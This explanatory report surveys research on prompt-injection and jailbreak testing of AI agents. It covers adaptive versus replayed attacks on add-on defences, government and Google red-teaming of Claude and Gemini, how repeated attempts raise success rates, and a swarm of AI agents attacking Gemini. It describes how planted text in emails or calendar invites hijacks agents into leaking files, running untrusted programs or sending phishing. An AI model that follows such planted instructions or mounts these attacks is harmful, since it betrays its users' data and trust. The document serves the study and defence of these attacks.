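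Feedback and a better search added 53 points here, and knowledge of the design added another 19. Keeping MELON's design secret had some value, since MELON stopped about a quarter of the attacks that worked without it, but that protection almost disappeared once the attacker knew the design. The human competition also suggests that attackers can succeed without this knowledge, since participants beat every challenge without being told whether a defence was in place.

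Zhan and colleagues compared strings optimised against an undefended agent with strings optimised against each of two defences. One defence was a perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns a very low probability, such as gibberish. The other paraphrased outside text before the agent read it.

| Defence and agent | String made for an undefended agent | String made for this defence |
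|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, Vicuna | 24% | 76% |
| Perplexity filter, Llama | 22% | 61% |
| Paraphrasing, Vicuna | 53% | 79% |
| Paraphrasing, Llama | 8% | 54% |

Knowing the defence doesn't explain all of the difference. Zhan and colleagues, for instance, used longer strings and a longer search to beat paraphrasing. MELON gives a cleaner estimate of the effect of that knowledge, but only for one defence on one model.

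### Are these attackers realistic?

Nasr and colleagues wanted to find out whether the defences work, regardless of how much computing power it takes to break them. That is their reply to a company that might object that nobody will spend unlimited computing power on breaking its chatbot. They point out that a defence that a cluster of processors can break in a day is unlike a good cipher, which would take more computing power to break than anyone has.

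In practice, their search needed only limited resources. In the scenarios where it succeeded, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110, depending on the model and the defence. Zhan and colleagues needed about half an hour on one graphics processor for each string.

It is harder to argue that the attackers' access is realistic. Zhan and colleagues' attacker could see the weights and prompts of both the agent and the defence, while the outsider in the EchoLeak attack couldn't send a query to the victim's Copilot. An outsider can often practise on a separate copy, by subscribing to the same product or downloading the same filter. But the victim's system will have different settings and data, so some attacks will fail there. The published rates are therefore not forecasts of how often real attacks will succeed.

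Nasr and colleagues picked whichever attack suited each defence, because a real attacker would do the same, though they used the same search method on all eight defences they tested in AgentDojo. A developer could also object to picking attacks this way, but a successful attack within the threat model refutes a claim of security however the tester chose it.

These results are much harder to use for ranking defences. Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing rates across the twelve defences, because they followed each one's original test procedure where they could. The 100% for Circuit Breakers is the success rate of jailbreaks on HarmBench, while the 71% for PIGuard is the success rate of prompt injections in AgentDojo. The Gemini table allows a fairer comparison, but only for one search method, and another method might rank the defences differently.

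Nasr and colleagues argue that filters are worth having against unskilled attackers, but their figures support this for only some of the filters. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard reduced the success rate of the fixed attack from 30% to zero and Protect AI halved it, but with either filter the model completed far fewer tasks. PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced the success rate. The fixed attack used only one template, so these two filters may do better against others.

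Developers could also combine several defences, which Zhan and colleagues didn't test. Munirathinam built a set of detectors and tested it in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) against an attack designed to evade one of them. The attack got past that detector in all 20 attempts, but the full set caught all 20. This is encouraging, but the test doesn't show how the set would do against an attack designed to evade all the detectors at once.

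Nasr and colleagues' results are less encouraging. They ran their search against PIGuard on both Llama 3.3 70B and Meta SecAlign, a defended version of the same model. If the two defences reinforced each other, the attack should have succeeded less often on Meta SecAlign, but it succeeded 64% of the time there and 61% of the time on the ordinary Llama model.

Neither study took a random sample of defences, so the failure of all twelve in one and all eight in the other can't show what share of defences in general would fail. Nasr and colleagues also left out systems that plan an agent's actions before it reads any outside text, because planted instructions can't change the plan and the attack would have failed in most of their scenarios. The two studies do establish that developers can't infer from a near-zero success rate on fixed attacks that a defence will hold against someone who adapts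 to it. That conclusion doesn't depend on unlimited computing power or on comparing one defence with another. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, PIGuard and MELON both stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search beat them in 71% and 89% of scenarios respectively.

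## Two retrained models under old and new attacks

Most of the defences that Nasr, Zhan and their colleagues broke were added to a model that someone else had trained. A company that trains its own models can also change the model itself, but it then needs to know whether the new version resists prompt injection in general or only the attacks that used to work. Two published tests help answer this, because each used old and new attacks on the same model. The US government published a test of an upgraded Anthropic model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in January 2025, and Google DeepMind published tests of its Gemini models that May.

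Newer models have replaced both. For example, *PI-Hunter* (2026) uses Gemini 3.1 Pro, and the competition that Dziemian and colleagues describe included Claude Opus 4.5. The success rates in the two tests are therefore a poor guide to current products. Attackers can still hijack newer models, though. Participants in that competition successfully attacked each of the 13 models at least once, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*.

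### From 11% to 81%

The American and British governments' AI safety institutes jointly tested the upgraded Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024 (US AISI and UK AISI, 2024). The American institute, now called CAISI, also studied how easily an attacker could hijack an agent built on the model. It used AgentDojo, the simulated workplace in which Nasr and colleagues later ran their search.

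The upgraded Sonnet was among the best models at resisting hijacking in AgentDojo's own tests. CAISI describes it as significantly more robust than the earlier Sonnet against attacks that testers had already used. The strongest of these baseline attacks succeeded 11% of the time.

CAISI staff and red-teamers from the British institute then wrote attacks specifically for this model. They developed the attacks on a random subset of the user tasks in Workspace, AgentDojo's environment for office work, and tested them on user tasks they had set aside. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time.

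The model was much easier to hijack than the old attacks had indicated. The upgrade may still have helped against the new attacks, but this can't be judged without their success rate on the earlier Sonnet, which CAISI doesn't give.

### Attacks can be too narrow as well

CAISI set some user tasks aside to check whether attacks developed on other tasks would still work, much as a tester keeps some attacks from a defender. Suppose the red team practises on a request to summarise Tuesday's meeting. It might plant a note claiming that the minutes are incomplete until the agent forwards a certain file. The note could work every time on that task but fail when the user asks the agent to book a room. A real attacker rarely knows what the user will ask. In the EchoLeak attack on Copilot, the email had to work with whatever question the employee typed.

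Red teams also try many versions of an attack and keep the best one, which inflates its score on the practice tasks, just as picking the lowest-scoring defence makes a developer's results look better than they should. Running the chosen attack on held-out tasks removes this bias. Some bias would return if CAISI compared several finished attacks on those tasks and reported the highest score, but that couldn't plausibly explain a 70-point gap.

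The held-out tasks still came from Workspace, the same environment as the practice tasks, so the attacks might have worked only there. CAISI therefore ran the attacks in AgentDojo's other three environments, which cover travel, banking and the messaging program Slack, and they succeeded there too. CAISI concludes that real attackers may succeed without detailed knowledge of their target.

This partly addresses the concern that an attack developed on a separate copy of an agent will fail on the victim's copy. But all four environments belong to one testing framework, so they may resemble one another more than two companies' products do. The team also knew which model it was attacking, and the test doesn't show whether the attacks would work on other models.

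CAISI changed the attackers' goals as well, adding malicious tasks that AgentDojo lacked, such as downloading and running a program from an untrusted address, copying all of a user's cloud files to a stranger, and sending a personalised phishing email to everyone the user was due to meet. The agent frequently carried them out. CAISI also spent several days improving the framework, including by fixing bugs in the original scenarios. A faulty scenario can make an attack fail for reasons unrelated to the model's robustness.

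The percentages alone don't measure how much effort an attacker would need. CAISI doesn't say how many attacks the red team discarded before finding the one that reached 81%. A determined attacker could also repeat an attack, as CAISI did 25 times in another part of the study.

### Replaying old attacks on a new Gemini

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind ran new attacks against both the older and the newer Gemini model, a comparison missing from the Claude test. In one scenario, an attacker plants text, called a trigger, in an email that Gemini reads. The attack succeeds if the trigger makes Gemini send the user's private information to the attacker.

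They used three automated methods to find triggers:

- Actor Critic: a language model writes triggers and revises them according to how likely each one makes Gemini to do what the attacker wants.
- Beam Search: a program starts with a plain malicious request, adds random tokens to the end, and keeps those that make success more likely.
- TAP: the rewriting method from the HarmBench tests, which uses Gemini's replies but not the probabilities behind them.

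Google trained Gemini 2.5 on attacks produced by the same kinds of search. Shi and colleagues then replayed attacks they had optimised against Gemini 2.0. The old attacks succeeded 92% of the time on Gemini 2.0 and 18% on Gemini 2.5, across 1,799 prompts involving five tools. But when they optimised new attacks against Gemini 2.5, the success rate reached 94.6% in a scenario involving the user's calendar.

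The difference between 18% and 94.6% doesn't measure the effect of adapting the attack, because the two figures come from different sets of scenarios. The 18% is an average over five tools, while the 94.6% is the highest result from any scenario. If the prompts were spread evenly over the tools, the 18% average could mean that the old attacks succeeded 90% of the time with one tool and never with the other four. Measuring the effect of adapting the attack would require running the old and new attacks on Gemini 2.5 in the same scenario.

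### How much the retraining helped

The replayed attacks don't give a fair measure of the retraining either. Shi and colleagues had optimised them against Gemini 2.0, so the attacks would probably have done worse on almost any other model, even one whose developer had done nothing about prompt injection. A better comparison lets the attacker optimise new attacks against each model.

| Attacks | Success on Gemini 2.0 | Success on Gemini 2.5 | Fall |
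|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised against Gemini 2.0 and replayed | 92% | 18% | 74 points |
| Optimised separately against each model (average) | 89.4% | 42.1% | 47.3 points |

Shi and colleagues report an average reduction of approximately 47%, which matches the fall in percentage points. As a proportion of the original attack success rate, the reduction is about 53%, so Gemini 2.5 resisted roughly half of the newly optimised attacks that would have succeeded against its predecessor. That is an improvement, but a much smaller one than against the replayed attacks.

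Some of it may have causes other than training on attacks, since Gemini 2.5 was a new generation of model and differed from Gemini 2.0 in other ways. To isolate the effect of that training, Google would have to compare Gemini 2.5 with a copy trained the same way but without the attacks.

In *Gemini 2.5*, Google's technical report on the models, Comanici, Bieber and colleagues (2025) give separate results for the email scenario. They tested the best trigger from each method on 500 held-out scenarios. As with CAISI's held-out tasks, a trigger does better on these if it works in many situations. Flash is the smaller and cheaper version of Gemini, and Pro is the larger one. The rates for the 1.5 models are calculated from the changes that Comanici and colleagues report.

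| Attack | 1.5 Flash | 2.0 Flash | 2.5 Flash | 1.5 Pro | 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actor Critic | 96.2% | 68.0% | 40.8% | 98.2% | 61.4% |
| Beam Search | 84.4% | 67.2% | 4.2% | 99.4% | 63.8% |
| TAP | 82.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 87.8% | 30.8% |
| Highest of the three | 96.2% | 98.4% | 53.6% | 99.4% | 63.8% |

Between 1.5 Flash and 2.0 Flash, the average of the three attack success rates fell by about 10 points. The highest rate rose slightly because TAP became more successful, so an attacker who could choose the method was no worse off. All three rates then fell in 2.5 Flash, and the highest dropped by 45 points.

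On Gemini 2.5 Flash, TAP succeeded nearly 13 times as often as Beam Search, which succeeded 4.2% of the time. A tester who used only Beam Search would have wrongly concluded that Google had almost solved the problem. On 2.5 Pro, Beam Search was the most successful method and TAP the least, so a tester can't safely choose one method based on how it did on a related model. It's unclear why Beam Search did so poorly on 2.5 Flash. The model may have few weaknesses that random tokens can expose, or the retraining may have made them harder for Beam Search to find, much as gradient masking hides weaknesses in image classifiers.

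Attack success rates depended on the scenario as well as the method. Shi and colleagues report that the highest rate against Gemini 2.5 in the email scenario was 53.6%, but an attack in the calendar scenario reached 94.6%. Google DeepMind's *Advancing Gemini's security safeguards* (2025), which announced their work, calls Gemini 2.5 "our most secure model family to date". On average, the results support that comparison with earlier Gemini models, but the calendar result would still worry someone whose assistant reads invitations from strangers.

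Even the newly optimised attacks may be too easy a test for Gemini 2.5, because Shi and colleagues found the new triggers with the same algorithms they had used in training. R2D2, the model that Mazeika and colleagues trained to resist GCG, did far worse against language models that rewrote their prompts than against GCG itself. A human red team or an unfamiliar search method might likewise do better against Gemini 2.5 than the attacks in these averages did. The calendar result also shows that training on an attack method doesn't necessarily protect a model from another run of the same method.

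### When the older attack does better

Shi and colleagues also tested eight defences that a developer can add to Gemini 2.0 without retraining it. They first replayed triggers optimised against the undefended model, then ran the three attack methods again with each defence in place. This gave 24 comparisons between an older attack and an adaptive one.

The adaptive attack did at least as well as the older one in 16 of them. In the other eight, the older attack did better. For two of the defences, the older attacks also produced the highest success rate of all:

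| Defence on Gemini 2.0 | Highest rate, older attacks | Highest rate, adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity filter, which blocks improbable text | 99.8% | 75.0% |
| Classifier that checks the data the agent retrieves | 68.2% | 14.8% |

An attacker who knows about a defence can still reuse an old trigger, so the best attack available to that attacker must do at least as well as the old one. When the measured adaptive rate is lower than the old attack's rate, the search has failed to find the best attack, and for the classifier it fell far short.

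Shi and colleagues suspect that the defence makes the search itself harder. Both Actor Critic and Beam Search depend on small differences between failed attempts. If a classifier blocks nearly every early attempt, the attacker learns little about which one to improve, and the search may stall. An older trigger avoids this problem because the attacker found it with no defence in place. If it reads like ordinary text, it may also get past a perplexity filter unchanged.

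Luck probably plays a part too. When a defence does nothing, the old trigger and the new one both come from searches of what is effectively the same system, and either search could turn out better. The perplexity filter may be an example, since it let through almost every attempt with the best of the older triggers. A tester could check by repeating each search several times. If the adaptive rate varied by 25 points from run to run, chance alone could explain the filter's two results. The 53-point gap for the classifier would be harder to explain by chance.

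Shi and colleagues advise testers to run both kinds of attack. Testers should then report the higher success rate for each defence, which is 99.8% for the perplexity filter and 68.2% for the classifier. Replaying old triggers adds little work, because testers already have them. Testers could also start the adaptive search from the old triggers, so that it begins with something that works.

An attacker who can try both triggers on the same target may succeed more often than with either one alone. Against the classifier, the combined success rate could be as high as 83.0% if the older and adaptive attacks were tested on the same scenarios.

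Old attacks are also useful for comparing models. Comanici and colleagues say that Google regularly updates the prompts in its internal safety evaluations before a release, and withholds individual prompts from the developers to prevent overfitting. They acknowledge that the updates make strict comparisons between generations of models difficult. Running an unchanged older set alongside the new one would allow such comparisons, though a drop in the old attacks' success rate would not by itself show general robustness.

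### The 6.2% result

When Shi and colleagues combined the retrained Gemini 2.5 with an add-on defence, the highest attack success rate fell to 6.2%, the lowest worst-case figure in the Gemini study. They don't report optimising the attacks again against this combination.

If the attacks were made for a system with only one of the two parts and then replayed, the 6.2% resembles the 18% for old attacks on Gemini 2.5, and a new search might raise it considerably. If the attacks were adapted to the combination, the figure is much stronger evidence. Like the adaptive result for the classifier, it could still be too low if the extra defence made the search harder.

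The combination may be better than either part, because a retrained model could stop some attacks that the add-on misses, and an attacker would have to find text that gets past both. But Nasr and colleagues found no such benefit from combining PIGuard with Meta SecAlign. A convincing test of the Gemini combination would run all three methods against the complete system, replay the best triggers found against each part, and include the calendar scenario.

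## How budget, repeated attempts and attacker skill change the result

The attack success rates for Gemini 2.5 came from three search programs, and a longer search or a more skilled attacker might have succeeded more often. The success rate of any held-back attack likewise depends on how many times the attacker can try and on who or what is attacking.

### Why 25 tries reached only 80%

A language model's output is partly random, so an attack that fails once can succeed the next time. That is why CAISI's average success rate against the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 57% to 80% over 25 tries.

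The formula for independent attempts, 1 − (1 − p)^K, predicts a much larger rise. With p at 57% and K at 25, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.43^25, or less than one in a billion. If every task had had a 57% success rate per attempt, the average would have risen to almost exactly 100%. The tasks must therefore have differed greatly in difficulty. For example, if attacks worked 71% of the time on four tasks and never on a fifth, the average would be 57% for one attempt and 80% for 25. CAISI's results don't divide this cleanly, but it reports a high success rate for getting the agent to run a malicious program and a low one for stealing the user's files.

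Applying the formula to an average success rate gives an upper limit on how often repeated attempts succeed. When scenarios differ in difficulty, many of the extra attempts go to easy ones the attacker has already beaten, and the success rate on hard ones barely rises. Results for newer models show the same pattern. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates from a benchmark by the security firm Gray Swan, and VentureBeat reports on the February 2026 system card (a developer's account of how it tested a model) for Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 includes a comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

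| Model | One try | Number of tries | Predicted by the formula | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57% | 25 | Almost 100% | 80% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a computer screen | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |

For Opus 4.5, the formula is nearly right for ten tries but badly wrong for 100, so testers have to make 100 tries to find out what happens after 100. The setting also matters. The attack that beat Opus 4.6 on a computer screen failed all 200 times in a restricted coding environment. The 78.6% success rate on the screen may be imprecise, because it may come from only 14 scenarios. Eleven successes in 14 would give that rate, and Anthropic used 14 screen scenarios in its July tests.

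### Attempts and scenarios in the system cards

Anthropic's July card gives two success rates for each test: the share of attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan, which had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5 with extended thinking, which lets the model reason before it acts, Shade succeeded in 0.56% of attempts, but at least once in 13 of the 40 scenarios. In a separate test with web browsers, attackers had ten attempts at each of 129 scenarios. They succeeded in 3.70% of attempts, and at least once in 11 scenarios.

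In the 13 coding scenarios that Shade beat, fewer than 2% of its attempts worked on average, so a limit of one attempt would have stopped most of those attacks. In the 11 browser scenarios, more than 40% of attempts worked, so the same limit would have helped much less.

Anthropic's September 2026 card describes Claude Fable 5.1 as the company's most robust model yet on a benchmark of replayed competition attacks. An attacker succeeded 0.1% of the time with one try and 1.0% with 15. Yet Shade beat the same model in 31 of the 40 coding scenarios, and 9.26% of its attempts succeeded. The two tests use different scenarios and numbers of tries, so they don't isolate the effect of a better attacker, but they do show that the replayed attacks were a poor guide to what Shade could do.

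The two tests can also rank models differently. In the July card, replayed attacks given 15 tries succeeded 5.9% of the time against Claude Sonnet 5 and 2.0% against Opus 5. The order reversed with Shade, which succeeded in 7 coding scenarios against Sonnet 5 and 13 against Opus 5.

Between July and September, the number of coding scenarios in which Shade beat Opus 5 rose from 13 to 27. One likely reason is that the September tests included a safeguard that passes some requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, which Shade had beaten in 23 scenarios in July. Anthropic found that this switch did not weaken Fable 5.1 against replayed attacks, but Shade may exploit it better than those attacks do. Shade beat Sonnet 5 with extended thinking in 7 scenarios both times, and Anthropic doesn't list Sonnet 5 among the models that used the switch in the replayed-attack tests. The safeguard may therefore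 explain much of the rise, even if Opus 5 itself did not change.

Anthropic calls its threat model "deliberately permissive" because the attacker, Shade, practised on the same scenarios it was tested on. But the test may still be too easy for the defender, because Gray Swan trained Shade against earlier Claude models and ran it unchanged on the new ones. Training it against Fable 5.1 might have produced a stronger attacker.

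### Trying again and trying something better

An attacker with many tries can repeat one attack or revise it after each failure, and the formula can sometimes show whether revising helped. *BrowseSafe++* (2026) tests seven agents on 1,024 web tasks. The attacker starts each task with a fixed injection and can then revise it, making up to 64 attempts in all. The fixed injections succeeded against GPT-5.5 on 0.49% of tasks. If the attacker had simply repeated them, the formula's upper limit for 64 tries would be about 27%. The revised attacks succeeded on 65.23% of tasks, so the revisions must have helped.

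Adapting the attacks also changed how the agents ranked. The fixed injections succeeded about four times as often against Sonnet 5 as against GPT-5.5 (2.05% and 0.49%), but after adaptation Sonnet 5 was the most robust of the seven agents, with an attack success rate of 30.66%.

Letting an attacker revise its attempts doesn't always help. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes an attacking model that had ten turns to jailbreak a target and evade a monitor, and learned after each turn whether it had succeeded at either. Across 100 requests, each run 20 times, ten adaptive turns did no better than predicted for ten independent repeats of the first turn. Improving the attacker's instructions raised its single-turn success rate from 20% to 26%. Testers who give an attacker feedback should therefore check that it uses the feedback well.

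Extra attempts usually help most against models that are hard to beat. *Diagnose Before You Refine* (2026) tests JSB, a jailbreak method that revises its prompts using detailed feedback from a judge. Raising the limit from 10 to 40 queries increased JSB's average success rate on five open models only from 84.4% to 86.8%. On Claude Haiku 5.5, raising the limit from 5 to 40 queries increased the success rate from 14% to 31%. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) reports a similar pattern on OpenAI's open gpt-oss models, where most of the gains came between 10 and 50 attempts and success rates improved little after that.

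The number of tries allowed can change which of two attacks looks better. In *Divide and Inject* (2026), one method succeeded 61.4% of the time at the full budget and a rival 32.8%, but on GPT-4.1 the rival was ahead early in the search. A single success rate can't show this. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a score that gives a jailbreak full credit if it works on the first query and less the more queries it needs. That distinguishes quick attacks from slow ones, but it still reduces the search to one number. A graph of success against the number of tries would let readers find the success rate at the budget they expect their own attackers to have.

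### Practice attempts and real ones

Anthropic points out that real attackers often don't know the details of the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts make them easier to detect. How much this protects a user depends on where the attempts take place. Someone trying to jailbreak a chatbot usually has to do it on the developer's own service, where the developer can slow down or ban the account. But an attacker who plants instructions in an email may be able to practise first on a separate copy of the system, where limits on attempts against the victim don't apply.

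An attacker can also spread attempts over many victims. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes. If the attack had an independent 0.1% chance of working on each recipient's agent, the chance of at least one success would be 63%, and the attacker may need only one employee's files.

Attackers need time and money to practise against a defence, and a defence can be useful because it makes them spend more of both. *SecPO* (2026) reports that its training method lowers the success rate of adaptive attacks and makes the successful ones take more resources to find. This helps against attackers who have a limited budget or many easier targets.

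### Sixteen agents searching together

*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) varies the attacker's skill and budget while keeping the scenarios the same. The researchers, who work at Google DeepMind, tested Google's Gemini models and three open-weight models.

Kurakin and colleagues generated 100 scenarios in which an agent uses software tools for a user, and planted text in the last result the agent reads. The attacker's goal was to make the agent call a particular tool unrelated to the user's request. In one example, the user wants to book a tutoring session and the planted text tries to make the agent record a health measurement. They made most of these actions harmless because they wanted to test whether a model would follow instructions in planted text, and a model might refuse a harmful instruction simply because it was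 harmful.

The attacker was a group of 16 AI agents, all running on the same model:

1. The agents work in eight teams of two. Each team starts with a description of a strategy and examples of texts that have worked before.
2. An agent writes a text, tests it on the target, and sees a score and how the target responded. Calling the right tool earns partial credit, and supplying the right details earns the rest.
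3. Agents leave notes for their teammates, read summaries of the other teams' notes, and can look up the best attempts so far.
4. The search ends when one text makes the target call the right tool with almost exactly the right details, or when every agent has used its 20 tests, a total of 320.

Kurakin and colleagues switched off the filters and other protections that normally surround the Gemini models. The attackers could not see the targets' reasoning. The table shows how many of the 100 scenarios the attack succeeded in.

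| Target | Attacker: Gemini 3.6 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 3.7 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, 150 queries | Gemini 4 Argon, 320 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 83 | 87 | 89 | 97 | 99 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 21 | 18 | 30 | 69 | 94 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 24 | 23 | 27 | 66 | 90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0 | 0 | 0 | 13 | 34 |
| Kimi K3 | 91 | 91 | 93 | 95 | 99 |
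| GLM-5.3 | 92 | 93 | 93 | 99 | 99 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94 | 93 | 97 | 99 | 99 |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted the three Flash models in every scenario, so a tester with only those models would have found no weakness in it. When Argon attacked itself, it resisted in 87% of scenarios after 150 queries and in 66% after the full budget of 320. The last 170 queries broke more scenarios than the first 150, so there is no sign that successes were tapering off.

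Argon was the best attacker against every other model, so having the same weaknesses as its target can be at most part of the reason it was good at attacking itself. Kurakin and colleagues found that Argon's agents converged on promising strategies sooner and were better at making the planted action look like a step the user's task required.

They suggest that skill at prompt injection correlates with skill at other kinds of hacking. On ExploitBench, a test of finding and exploiting software flaws, Argon scored 87.4% and the four other attackers they compared scored between 22.3% and 54.4%. But most of the evidence for the correlation comes from Argon. GLM-5.3 scored far higher than Kimi K3 on ExploitBench (54.4% compared with 32.2%), but both succeeded against Argon about 3% of the time.

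Two other experiments suggest that even the full-budget result could be too low. Gemini 3.8 Flash succeeded against Argon in 8 scenarios when it could read Argon's reasoning, and in none when it could not. Kurakin and colleagues also let the attackers add each successful method to their shared list of strategies, for use in later scenarios. When Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash, this raised the number of successes within 150 queries from 65 to 95, with the list starting empty in both cases. The results in the table come from a fixed list, but a real attacker would have no reason to stop adding successful methods.

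### How under 1% and 34% can both be right

Kurakin and colleagues also say that recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude score less than 1% on attacks replayed from the Gray Swan competition. This doesn't contradict Argon's 34%, because the two tests differ in several ways:

- Search: the replayed attacks came from attempts on other models, while the swarm searched for weaknesses in Argon itself.
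- Tries: the swarm had up to 320 queries per scenario.
- Goals: competitors had to get an agent to do something harmful, such as leaking private data. The swarm usually needed only a harmless action.
- Success: a competition attack usually had to keep the agent from revealing the action in its final answer. The swarm's attack succeeded as soon as the agent made the right tool call.

The last two differences make the swarm's task easier, so the gap between 1% and 34% overstates the benefit of adapting the attack. The effect of the goal is uncertain but could be large. In *BrowseSafe++*, attacks that only had to change Sonnet 5's answer succeeded 40.57% of the time, compared with 7.90% for attacks that had to change something in an application. This comparison is not between harmless and harmful goals, but it shows that changing the goal can alter the success rate about fivefold.

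A tester could separate these effects by running the swarm on the competition's scenarios with their original goals. Another useful test would keep the 100 new scenarios but replace each harmless action with a harmful one. Until someone runs these tests, the best evidence comes from comparisons within the table. Argon's failures rose from 0 to 13 when only the attacker changed, and from 13 to 34 when only the budget changed.

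Kurakin and colleagues defend the use of harmless goals by arguing that harmless actions can add up to a harmful one. Listing files, encrypting them and deleting the originals are all routine, but together they amount to a ransomware attack. But an attacker would need every step to work. If three steps each had an independent 34% chance, all three would succeed only about 4% of the time. The study tests single actions, so it doesn't measure how often a whole chain would succeed.

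### Evidence that newer models are harder to attack

Kurakin and colleagues also tried their method on 80 scenarios from AgentDojo, where the goals are malicious. GLM-5.3 attacked Gemini 3.6 Flash, this time with Google's outer protections switched on, and succeeded in 6 scenarios within 25 queries. An existing public attack succeeded in 2. That difference could easily be chance, so the test doesn't establish that their method is better than the older one. The same attacker had beaten the same model about 89% of the time on the new scenarios, with more queries and no outer protections, which shows how much the conditions matter.

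*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) gives more evidence that newer models are harder to attack. It tested two known methods on 80 pairs of user tasks and malicious tasks in AgentDojo. TAP, in which a language model rewrites its attacks, succeeded 45.2% of the time on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and 4.7% of the time on GPT-5. Crude orders claiming special authority often worked on Qwen3-4B at the first attempt but mostly failed on GPT-5, which tended to ignore them or ask the user for more details.

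GCG succeeded 24.1% of the time on Qwen3-4B, less often than TAP, and less than 1% of the time on GPT-5. The GPT-5 result is little evidence of how well the model would resist a gradient-based search, because its weights are secret and the researchers could only replay strings made for open models. Strings made for Qwen3-4B worked 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gradients seem to have helped little even on Qwen3-4B, where they were available, since replacing tokens at random worked about as well.

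TAP's 4.7% success rate is per attempt, but Hofer and colleagues report that TAP beat GPT-5 on 30% of the task pairs. They ran four separate searches for each pair and tested each resulting attack six times. Four attempts per pair with an average success rate of 4.7% could beat at most 19% of the pairs, so the 30% presumably counts a pair as beaten if any of the 24 tests succeeded.

The success rate also depended on the attacking model. When GPT-5 Mini wrote the attacks instead of GPT-5, the success rate against GPT-5 fell from 4.7% to 0.4%. This comparison used the harder version of TAP, which looks for one attack that works across many tasks. When TAP could write a separate attack for each task, the rate was 2.8% with GPT-5 Mini and 4.5% with GPT-5. Attacking was difficult partly because the attacking models sometimes refused to help. Some wrote planted text that warned the target not to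 trust that text.

Both studies suggest that a newer model can be much harder for the same attacker to beat. In Kurakin and colleagues' table, Gemini 3.6 Flash succeeded in 83 scenarios against itself, 21 against 3.7 Flash and none against Argon. But attackers can use newer models too. When each Gemini model attacked itself, 3.6 Flash succeeded within 150 queries in 83 scenarios, 3.7 Flash in 18, 3.8 Flash in 27 and Argon in 13. By that measure, most of the improvement came between the first two models, and later progress was much smaller than a test with an old attacker would suggest.

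## Repeated rounds of attack and repair

A developer can also use a strong attacker to improve the defence, by training each new version of a model on the attacks that beat the last one. Experiments with Go programs and language models suggest that new attacks don't run out, but that finding one can take much more effort.

### Stored attacks and fresh ones

The simplest approach is to collect successful attacks, add them to the training data and train the model once. But those attacks were the best ones against the old model. Training changes the model, and the new version may have weaknesses that none of the stored attacks exploit.

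The alternative is to generate fresh attacks against the current version throughout training. In 2018, Madry, Makelov and colleagues set out the standard formula for image classifiers in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The developer looks for the model weights θ that achieve

min_θ E[ max_{δ ∈ S} L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here x is an image, y is its correct label, δ is the attacker's change to the image, and S is the set of changes the attacker may make. L is the loss, which is high when the model is wrong, and E is an average over the training images. The attacker picks the most damaging change to each image, and the developer picks the weights that minimize the resulting loss. A training program approximates this by attacking the current model, adjusting the weights to resist the attack, and repeating.

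Stored attacks come from a search against an earlier model with weights θ₀, so the developer achieves only

min_θ E[ L(θ, x + δ(θ₀), y) ]

This average can fall almost to zero while some other permitted change still fools the model every time.

Generating fresh attacks helps only with attacks the search can find. The formula calls for the strongest attack in S, but the program trains on the strongest one the search finds. R2D2, for instance, learned to resist the GCG attacks generated during its training but barely resisted TAP. Even a new run of a familiar search can succeed, as Google found with Gemini 2.5.

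### Nine rounds of Go

In the board game Go, players capture stones by surrounding them. The best programs play far better than any human, but *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes an attacking program that beat one of them, KataGo. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small group, then surrounds and captures the ring, which KataGo wrongly evaluates as safe. The attacker otherwise plays poorly and loses to amateurs. One of the researchers learned to carry out the attack by hand and beat several top programs with it.

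Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences for the Go program KataGo. They chose Go because it should be easier to defend than most systems. An attacker can make only legal moves, and a program doesn't have to play worse in ordinary games to resist attacks, whereas a stricter message filter usually blocks more harmless messages. The attackers in the study could query KataGo's neural network but couldn't see its weights.

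KataGo's developer had already introduced one of the defences. From December 2022, some of the games KataGo played against itself in training started from hand-written positions containing rings. The share of these games began at 0.08% and grew to a few tenths of a percent. KataGo stopped losing to the original attacker, so the researchers trained new attackers.

The table shows how often each attacker won. KataGo plays better when it searches more before each move, and Tseng and colleagues consider it superhuman at 64 or more search steps.

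| Defence | Attacker | Search steps per move | Attacker wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Original ring attack | 4,096 | 97% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2023) | Retrained ring attack | 4,096 | 47% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | Ring attack, retrained again | 4,096 | 65% |
| Hand-written positions (December 2023) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Hand-written positions (May 2024) | Attack with a larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
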